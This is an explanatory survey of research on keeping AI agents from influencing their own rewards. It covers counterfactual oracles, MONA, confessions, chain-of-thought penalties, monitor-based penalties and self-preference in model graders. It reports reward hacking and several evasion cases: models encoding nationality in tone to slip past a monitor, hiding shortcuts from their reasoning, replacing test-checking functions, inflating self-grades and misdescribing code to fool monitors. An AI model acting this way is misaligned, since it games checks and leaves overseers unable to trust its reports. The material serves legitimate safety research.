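The method depends on clean initial data. For the grid tasks, the researchers first trained the agent in a copy of the world where the exploit was impossible. When they skipped this step in one task, the check gave no protection. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the initial reward model worked as well as the full method, so much of the protection apparently came from the clean data. The check was needed in the other two, where the frozen model contained errors. The check also made training on the robot tasks 1.8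 to 4.2 times slower.

If the initial reward model already rewards an exploit, the check will not block it. Opryshko and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent circled to collect boosts instead of finishing the course. The check would not block this behavior if the initial reward model already rewarded collecting boosts.

### When the reward function receives false information

Judging plans by the current reward function doesn't help if that function's input misrepresents the world. In another version of rocks and diamonds, the agent sees only four nearby squares and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area, so a standard agent fills its view with fakes and goes to that area.

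Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. A **history-based reward** depends on everything the agent has seen and done, including adding the fakes. Such a reward can always work if some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the designer can reward only that policy. But a designer who knows the right policy could program it directly. A practical history-based reward has to recognise honest work in many forms, much as Zheng and colleagues' monitoring system is meant to do from records of a run.

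A **belief-based reward** depends on the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. If the agent covers its camera with a picture of a diamond, it can still correctly estimate that no diamond is there. Training the agent to predict its later observations encourages accurate estimates, because the camera may be uncovered later and show whether the diamond is there. This works only if the designer can read the agent's estimate and later observations reveal the truth at least sometimes.

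One of the grid tasks that Opryshko and colleagues used illustrates the second remedy. An agent waters tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their check stopped the agent from using the bucket only when they gave it a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes.

### Learning a reward without steering it

Developers often want an agent to learn its reward from people as it works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares such an agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The child will adopt whichever goal the parent names, and banking brings a reward of 10 while medicine brings a reward of 1.

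| What the parents would say | Can the child steer the answer? | Name for the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Yes, by choosing whom to ask | Riggable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Not on average, though the choice of parent can change the answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| They always agree | No, asking only reveals the answer | Uninfluenceable |

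A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function that the agent expects to learn on average. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions cannot change. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable.

An unriggable process can still let an agent switch to a reward that is easier to earn. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, the chance that it ends up being rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

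Riggable processes can lead an agent to avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues put the career example on a grid, with money worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor and a penalty of 0.1 for each step. In one test, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, the agent gave each career equal weight, so it expected a reward of 4.9 for going straight to the money. It did so without ever asking, and its true reward was −0.1.

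They fix this by having the agent use the reward it would have learned under a default policy. For example, a developer might tell an agent to maximise whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but this doesn't change what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off. In the grid test, the default policy was to ask the mother, and the corrected agent went straight to the stethoscope for a true reward of 0.9.

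The agent must be able to work out what would have happened under the default policy, and it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under that policy. It may still have a strong enough incentive to get information by unacceptable means, such as interrogating the user. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Developers would therefore have to settle a lot in advance, when they know least about what will go wrong.

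### Choosing which causal paths count

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise several of these proposals. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A user's political beliefs are one example, and the program that computes a reward is another. A path-specific objective gives the agent no credit for what it achieves through the delicate part:

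1. The designer draws a causal diagram and marks the delicate part.
2. The designer chooses a default action or policy and predicts how the delicate part would have turned out under it.
3. For each action the agent could take, the algorithm calculates the reward with the delicate part held at that predicted outcome, while everything else responds to the action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest result.

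Medical researchers use similar calculations to estimate how much of a treatment's effect occurs through a particular causal path. Applied to an agent's score, the method would hold the grader fixed and count only the agent's effect through the task itself.

In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short way. A standard agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so the short way appears worthless and it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate part of the environment, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

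Farquhar and colleagues treat current-reward-function optimisation, counterfactual rewards and decoupled approval as special cases that differ in what they hold fixed. The reward is difficult to calculate because, beyond a single time step, no experiment can generally measure an action's effect along chosen paths alone, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

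An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. It can still influence its score if people act on its answers, since a confident forecast that a company will do well may attract investors and come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which gets a score only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure. An automated scorer then waits for the outcome and compares the two. The reward is:

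*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

*I* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true outcome, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule that gives the best expected score to an honest estimate, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle does best by reporting the value of *F* it expects if nobody reads the answer. Manipulating people can't improve its score, because the score is always 0 when people read the answer.

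The drawback is that the oracle learns only from erased answers, which people cannot use. If it needs 1,000 scored answers to learn a subject and the system erases 1% of answers, it will have to answer about 100,000 questions. Erasing a smaller share would spread the 1,000 unread answers over more questions but wouldn't reduce their number.

The restriction also limits what people can ask. A question about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is erased. People also cannot ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

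Erasure is similar to blinding the patients and doctors in a trial, because people cannot change an outcome in response to information they don't have. It is less like blinding the outcome assessor, since the scorer has to see the answer to mark it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody can manipulate the scorer. The oracle also must not be able to predict an erasure, just as a recruiter must not be able to predict the next treatment assignment. If it could tell that people would read an answer, its expected reward would be zero whatever it wrote, and it would have no incentive to be accurate. Each erasure also leaves people without an answer they could have used, whereas blinding a trial leaves every result available.

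*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids this sacrifice by having erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the oracle's safety depends on that model.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The oracle's error fell to zero only for predictions that nobody saw.

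In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a counterfactual answer no longer describes the actual world once someone has read it. In the experiment, the only prediction that would come true after people read it is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. But some questions have several answers that would come true if people read them. If investors will read a forecast of a start-up's chances, both 10% and 90% might come true, and an oracle that can choose between them can influence the outcome. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range determined by a fixed rule. For a simple question, the range runs from what would happen if no answer were given to the figure that repeated questioning would settle on. For the company above, this would be 6 to 10.5, if people reacted to a range much as they react to a single number.

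The objection is weaker for warnings. Someone who asks about a future disaster wants to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can try to prevent it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that needs no erasures. It learns to predict from a fixed set of data, and developers never use the effects of its published predictions to train it or to choose between versions of it. If several predictions would come true once published, a separate program chooses between them using auditable rules. Heitzig suggests using the range instead, which would make this choice unnecessary.

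### Influence without an incentive

An agent with any of these objectives can still affect its grader by accident. Farquhar and colleagues simulated an article recommender whose users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Scoring the system as if its recommendations had not changed users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, as they did even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence something delicate makes it safe only if it is also stable, meaning that ordinary side effects do it little harm. An isolated reward program may be stable, but a person's opinions may be less so, particularly if the most interesting articles are also the most radicalising.

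*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) makes the stronger objection that the agent may continue to manipulate people as if the incentive were still there. Suppose a game company's system chooses opponents for new players to get those players to buy expensive weapons. Losing to someone with a flashy mace makes a player overrate maces, but also teaches the player how to use one. To remove the incentive to mislead, the designer has the system predict what players would buy if their opinions of the weapons had not changed.

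The system then has to predict the purchases of a player who has learned to use a mace but whose opinion of maces has not improved. Its data may contain no such player. The remedy works if the system attributes past purchases to the change in opinion. But attributing them to the new skill fits the data equally well, and a system that does so will keep promoting the mace.

In reply, the researchers behind the diagrams agreed that an agent can still influence something it has no incentive to influence. They now use the term "instrumental control incentive" for influence that is a means to a reward rather than a side effect. This makes the claim more precise but doesn't solve the problem with the mace, which arises because the system has learned the wrong causes.

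Another reply to Armstrong and Gorman describes a case in which the remedy does help. A website suggests five posts, one at a time, and a visitor leaves the first time they don't click. The visitor has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but reading that first panda post makes them certain to click on every later panda post.

| Posts | Expected clicks, counting the change of opinion | Expected clicks, ignoring it |
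|---|---|---|
| Five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five about pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A system that simply maximises clicks shows pandas, but it shows cats if its objective leaves out its effect on the visitor's opinions. The system then has no incentive to change the visitor's mind, though some of its posts may still do so.

Even with a correct causal model, a trained agent may not do what its objective favours. The diagrams show what an agent would gain, but training produces whatever behaviour the algorithm finds. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained on two tasks and rewarded for relieving simulated needs, with a provable limit on the total reward. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked, but in both tasks the trained agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving it. A small penalty for the action that reset their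 needs restored the intended behaviour.

Training might also produce a system with goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues answer this worry with a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Before training begins, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. *R* is the largest of these shares, and *C* is the most that training could multiply it. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects. They have not measured either quantity, and the design still lacks a finished method for preparing the training data.

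## Separating feedback from the agent when training language models

Researchers tested most of the objectives above in grid worlds and other simple simulations. A language model can influence its score more directly, because developers increasingly ask models to judge their own answers. If that judgement sets the reward, a model can increase its reward just by rating its answers more highly.

### Models that grade themselves

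Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, to do single-digit arithmetic and to summarise news articles in one sentence. They trained each model under three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward |
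|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside measure of accuracy |
| Honest | Yes | The same outside measure |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade models received the same request to grade themselves. The only difference was whether the grade counted toward the reward, so any extra inflation under Selfgrade comes from the reward and not from self-grading itself.

Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. Part of the difference comes from worse summaries rather than higher grades. Llama's accuracy was about 0.05 under Selfgrade, where nothing rewarded a good summary, and about 0.20 in the Control condition.

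A short proof shows why a model gets more reward by inflating its own grades. A model that always gives itself 1 gets the maximum reward every time. If honest grading yields an average reward of at most *r*, the model loses an average of at least 1 − *r* with each honest grade. Later rewards can't make up the loss, because a model that always gives itself 1 also gets the maximum at every later step. For example, a model whose summaries deserve 0.2 loses 0.8 each time it grades one honestly.

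Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 under Selfgrade. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative for reviews and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear. Mistral kept an arithmetic accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat task success and inflation as separate sources of reward. But right answers earned no reward under Selfgrade, so Mistral may have kept a skill it already had.

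Africa and Ting call the 0.55 that remained for summaries baseline overconfidence. Ignoring the grade removes the incentive to inflate it but does not train the model to make it accurate. Because the outside reward does not depend on which grade the model samples, it doesn't push the grade up or down on average. Inflated ratings cancel out in decoupled approval for the same reason.

Some of the 0.55 may come from the measure of accuracy. Africa and Ting scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. A model could look overconfident by this measure even if a human reader would have given the summary the same grade as the model did.

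They also warn that more capable models might inflate grades that don't affect the reward, for example if they expect developers to use the grades to decide whether to release them. Training two small models for 500 rounds could not test this.

### Feedback on each step of the work

An outside grader can judge the final result alone (outcome feedback) or each step that led to it (process feedback). In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They counted wrong final answers and had people look for faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer.

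| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| On whether final answers were right | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On solutions with steps written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On final answers, plus a reward model to pick the best of 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human-written steps, plus a reward model to pick the best of 96 attempts | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the models trained on final answers more often reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which checking only the answers would have missed. The size of this difference is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

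Process feedback alone doesn't stop an agent from using an early step to raise the reward for a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm credits each step with the rewards that follow it. If an agent writes the tests for its own program, easy tests lead to a high reward later, so training makes them more common even if a grader checks every test for errors.

### How MONA cuts off later rewards

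MONA, the method from Google DeepMind that combines one-step optimisation with far-sighted approval, removes this credit. The two kinds of training make an agent maximise different sums at each step:

ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA: reward for this step + an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

Later events never change the reward for an earlier step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

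One of the three test environments in *MONA* is a small grid where a camera watches a hole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera's view can earn that reward twice.

Suppose the intended plan takes 4 moves and the cheating plan takes 12. Their total rewards are 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary training favours cheating. If the overseer instead adds to each move's reward a forecast of the reward from finishing the job as intended, a move towards the hole leaves 3 moves to go and earns −0.01 + 0.97 = 0.96. A move towards the camera leaves 5 and earns 0.94. The agent therefore heads for the hole, and the overseer didn't have to consider the camera to achieve this.

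In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) reports from the project's released data that a neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, and had two steps each. In the first environment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. An automated grader rewarded tests for being correct, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to satisfy, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model earned less reward and wrote better programs.

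In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite.

The ordinarily trained model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor detected almost none of this, but decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities, which shows that the model was using nationality. The MONA-trained model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and swapping the nationalities had little effect.

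Both kinds of training used the same rewards in these two environments, so the difference comes from whether the first step was also trained on the reward for the second.

### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

A MONA agent cannot learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't foresee that it is good. *MONA* gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo, which in 2016 played a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have predicted that the move would turn out badly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned to play it.

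The experiments give little evidence of how much performance would be lost with MONA in practice. In the language-model environments, the reward lost under MONA came from cheating. The grid gives a better idea, because when the researchers added noise to the forecasts, the one-step agent did the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few moves ahead restored its performance, but letting it plan further ahead brought back the cheating.

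MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming environment, the model could have skipped the easy tests and written a program that looked up the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to influence the forecast for its current step, for instance by making a bad action sound promising. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent.

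*MONA* advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, arguing that developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company 18 months later, so that advice looks less safe now.

### Forecasts that depend on results

The protection disappears if the overseer bases the forecast on what actually happens. For the loan task, the researchers gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used the copy's decision as the approval. Although the frozen copy could not learn to cooperate, the model being trained learned to signal nationality to it through tone, and the copy's decisions came to depend on nationality.

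*MONA* ranks ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. At the safe end, an overseer judges whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the job. In a less restrictive version, the overseer judges how useful the step will be if the agent continues. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish and rewards each step according to the outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

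People can't forecast the value of millions of steps, so a practical system would need to learn to imitate their forecasts. Heath tried this in the camera grid with two simple models, one predicting whether a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to cheating. The approval was the first prediction minus the second. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it is unclear whether longer training would bring back the ability or the cheating.

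Explanations can also show an agent how to please its grader, as Huang and colleagues found when agents saw a panel's reasons for rejecting their work. In *DeepInnovator*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) responded to this kind of risk by separating advice from reward as they trained a model to improve research ideas in stages. One language model commented on each draft, and a different one decided whether the next draft was better, so echoing the comments should have earned no reward. The agent could still exploit the scorer's own preferences. An idea's length influenced its score, so Fan and colleagues had to penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000.

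### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

Africa and Ting's Honest condition separated the self-grade from the reward but did nothing to make it accurate. OpenAI has tried giving the self-report a reward of its own. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which the company used on a version of GPT-5 Thinking:

1. The model answers a request and receives the usual reward for the answer.
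2. A new message asks for a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one and mentions any doubts.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty.
4. That score affects only the confession, and nothing the model admits changes the reward for its answer.

OpenAI used this procedure 25% of the time in an otherwise standard training run, according to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare it to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. They add that, unlike someone who uses a real tip line, the model collects a reward for the report and also keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving (quoted in Willison, 2026).

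In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. For instance, if the model broke its instructions in 40% of answers, it would have failed to confess 11% of those violations.

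OpenAI also tested whether a model would learn to fool the grader of its confessions. It used a weak model to compute the rewards for both the answers and the confessions. The trained model learned to exploit the weak grader in its answers, which scored higher with that grader but lower with a stronger one. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because describing a violation truthfully, with evidence, is easier than inventing a consistent story that passes inspection.

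That explanation works best when the model has something concrete to admit. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, objects that a grader who can't tell whether an answer is good also can't tell whether a report saying "this is fine" is honest. The author expects confessions to help with obvious cheating by current models but not with systems that can predict which lies will succeed.

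A small reproduction by the blogger abhishuoza, using a model of about 8 billion parameters, gives some support to both sides. Training made the model's confessions more honest while it continued to cheat, and the confessions stayed honest under instructions that discouraged honesty, unless those instructions were an explicit jailbreak. But their honesty depended heavily on the model's ability to check its own work. OpenAI likewise found that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake.

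Confessions do not prevent misbehaviour, and the model still receives the reward for it. If a developer used the confession to take that reward away, admitting a violation would lower the model's reward, and training would favour silence. OpenAI proposes confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, which avoids this problem as long as nobody feeds the results back into the task reward.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

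Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to this reasoning as well, so the evidence developers use to detect cheating became part of the reward. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

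Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that the problem was growing, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The terms fell much more, which suggests that the model also wrote less about each shortcut, or less about shortcuts it considered and did not take.

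In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them, though it comes from one small run of each kind. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts. Cheng also notes that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so the effect may differ in other models.

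To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.2 on average because the task is hard, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 |
| Works honestly | 0.2 |

The penalty was meant to move the model from the first row to the third, but the second row earns the highest reward. A larger penalty would lower the reward in the first row, but the second row's would still be the highest, because the model can avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without describing it.

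Other experiments suggest that such silence can arise without a penalty aimed at the reasoning. In the loan task, the researchers once reversed the monitor's sign by mistake, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The model still hid it in the tone, probably because it was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect in open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When its researchers added a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt. The original models seldom wrote about cheating, so the penalty may have indirectly discouraged writing about it.

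Keeping the reasoning out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is truthful, but it removes one pressure that makes it less truthful. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still use the reasoning to find a flawed task, repair it and train again. But if they discard every run in which a monitor reads about cheating, they again select for models that don't mention cheating, though much more weakly than training would.

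### Penalties, screening and prompts on the same loophole

Penalties can work when they apply to the act itself. *Steering RL Training* compared several interventions on Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to solve programming problems. The prompt mentioned the function that would check the answer, and the model could replace that function with its own. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After training with no intervention, it got a wrong solution accepted this way in 79% of cases, and in another 14% it replaced the function even though its solution was right.

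The researchers used a monitor to flag cheating, then either cancelled the reward for a flagged answer (a penalty) or removed the answer from training (screening). With a perfect monitor, the cheating rate ended at about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Screening did slightly worse because it gave the model no reason to avoid replacing the function in answers that were otherwise correct, and the model did this more and more often.

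The monitors that developers would have in practice make mistakes:

- **A probe**, which reads the model's internal activity, was about 80% accurate during training. With penalties, cheating stayed at 0%. With screening, one of three runs learned to cheat.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5**, which read the answers, was only about 50% accurate, mostly because it flagged honest work. It caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating, so its penalties still gave protection, but two of three screened runs learned to cheat.
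- **The perfect monitor with 10% of its verdicts reversed** did worse than the probe. One of three runs with penalties learned to cheat, and the average rate was 15%.

Mistakenly penalizing good solutions also made the models worse at programming. At the same monitor accuracy, screening reduced programming performance by about 2 percentage points less than penalties did.

A penalty can also be too small. If a right answer scores 1, a flagged cheat scores 0 and the monitor catches 85% of cheats, then cheating scores 0.15 on average. On problems that the model solves honestly only 10% of the time, honest work averages 0.10, so training still reinforces cheating. Doubling the penalty, so that a flagged cheat scores −1, would lower cheating's average to −0.70.

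There were signs that the models learned to evade the monitors. In runs that ended in cheating, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training. In one run, the answers grew longer, and Claude was worse at judging long answers. In another, the model added more comments that misdescribed its code. These observations come from a few runs, and the researchers do not regard them as proof of evasion.

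The third intervention, inoculation prompting, uses no monitor. Developers tell the model during training that they want it to exploit the loophole, and remove the instruction afterwards, hoping the model will associate cheating with the instruction. Once the instruction was gone, the model cheated little in some runs and almost all the time in others. The prompt that best prevented cheating also reduced programming performance the most.

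Inoculation may be more useful for keeping learned cheating from spreading to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only*, a LessWrong post, summarises research at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Inoculation prompting reduced that spread, as did preventing the cheating and giving the models more varied safety training.

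MONA would not have stopped Qwen from cheating, because the model could write its solution and replace the checking function in a single answer. Closing the loophole was the most reliable remedy, and models trained without the loophole cheated about 0% of the time. In the loan task, by contrast, cheating took two steps. The monitor's penalty applied under both ordinary training and MONA, but the model got around the monitor under ordinary training, while MONA removed any incentive to try.

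## Hiding an output's origin from graders, and the test from the agent

A grader may score an answer differently if it knows which system wrote it, even when no agent can reach the grader. Evaluators can guard against this as clinical trialists do, by hiding the source from the grader. They can also hide information from the agent, such as that it is being tested or how they will score it.

### Model graders and their own answers

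Self-preference is the tendency of a model that grades answers to rate its own too highly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured it on tasks where a program can check whether an answer meets each requirement. They had 12 models grade one another's answers and looked only at requirements that an answer had failed. For each grader, they calculated:

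ratio = share of its own failures that it wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of the 12 graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.8) and GPT-5 (20). Graders also tended to favour other models from their own family. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In an instruction-following task, a majority vote of five graders from different families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

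A grader may also pass its own faulty program without recognising the program as its own, because the misunderstanding that caused the fault could keep the grader from noticing the fault. Pombal and colleagues still found self-preference after controlling for task difficulty, but that doesn't rule out misunderstandings specific to one model as a cause.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* When a grader's own answer was worse than a rival's, they replaced it with an equally bad answer to the same question from a third model. If the grader prefers that answer to the rival's as often as it preferred its own, it is misjudging the question rather than favouring itself. Both comparisons use the same question, much as trials with two assessors have both assess the same patient.

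| Grader and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading test | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading test | 30.0% | −6.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout, reading test | 35.3% | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general requests | 43.5% | 22.9 |

About half of the self-preference results that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced lost statistical significance after this correction. Some graders do favour their own outputs, but older measurements of self-preference often included ordinary grading errors.

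### What a label does

Hiding the author's name is the simplest form of masking, and the evidence for it is strong. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for each title, with no author labels, true labels or false ones. The table shows how often two of the graders picked their own posts.

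| Grader | No labels | True labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 46.7% | 60% | 18.5% (labelled Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (labelled Claude) |

The posts stayed the same, so the labels caused these swings. The exact size of the swings is uncertain because there were only 30 posts. Gemini marked its own posts down when it saw its name on them, so at least part of the effect comes from the models' reputations rather than from self-preference.

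In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided the effects of reputation by naming no model, and of writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 elements from a shared list of 200, 30 times. The same models then graded the selections. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But models that scored their own selections highly often received high scores from other models too. Chae and colleagues adjusted for this and for how strict each grader was. They also excluded two graders that used just two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every measure. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points on a 7-point scale.

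They then took pairs of selections that a grader had scored about equally and described each one as either the grader's own or another language model's. Calling a selection the grader's own raised its score by 0.43 points on average. Whether the description was true made no difference. Selections described as the grader's own averaged 4.92 when they were and 4.91 when they weren't. In a repeat with research proposals, describing a proposal as the grader's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score.

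Leaving out the label has no downside when the grader doesn't need to know the author. Some systems include the label by design, such as those in which a model reviews and improves its own draft.

### Recognising a model without its name

Removing the name from an output doesn't remove other clues to its origin. The story selections in Chae and colleagues' experiment contained no text by the models, yet a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time by comparing it with the five most similar ones. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The models showed no preference for their own selections, so a clue that a classifier can find doesn't necessarily influence a grader.

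The length of an answer can also reveal which model wrote it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American physicians to compare answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. They hid the names and formatted every answer the same way. But GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, so a physician who assumed that the shorter answer was GPT-5.5's would have been right that often in those comparisons.

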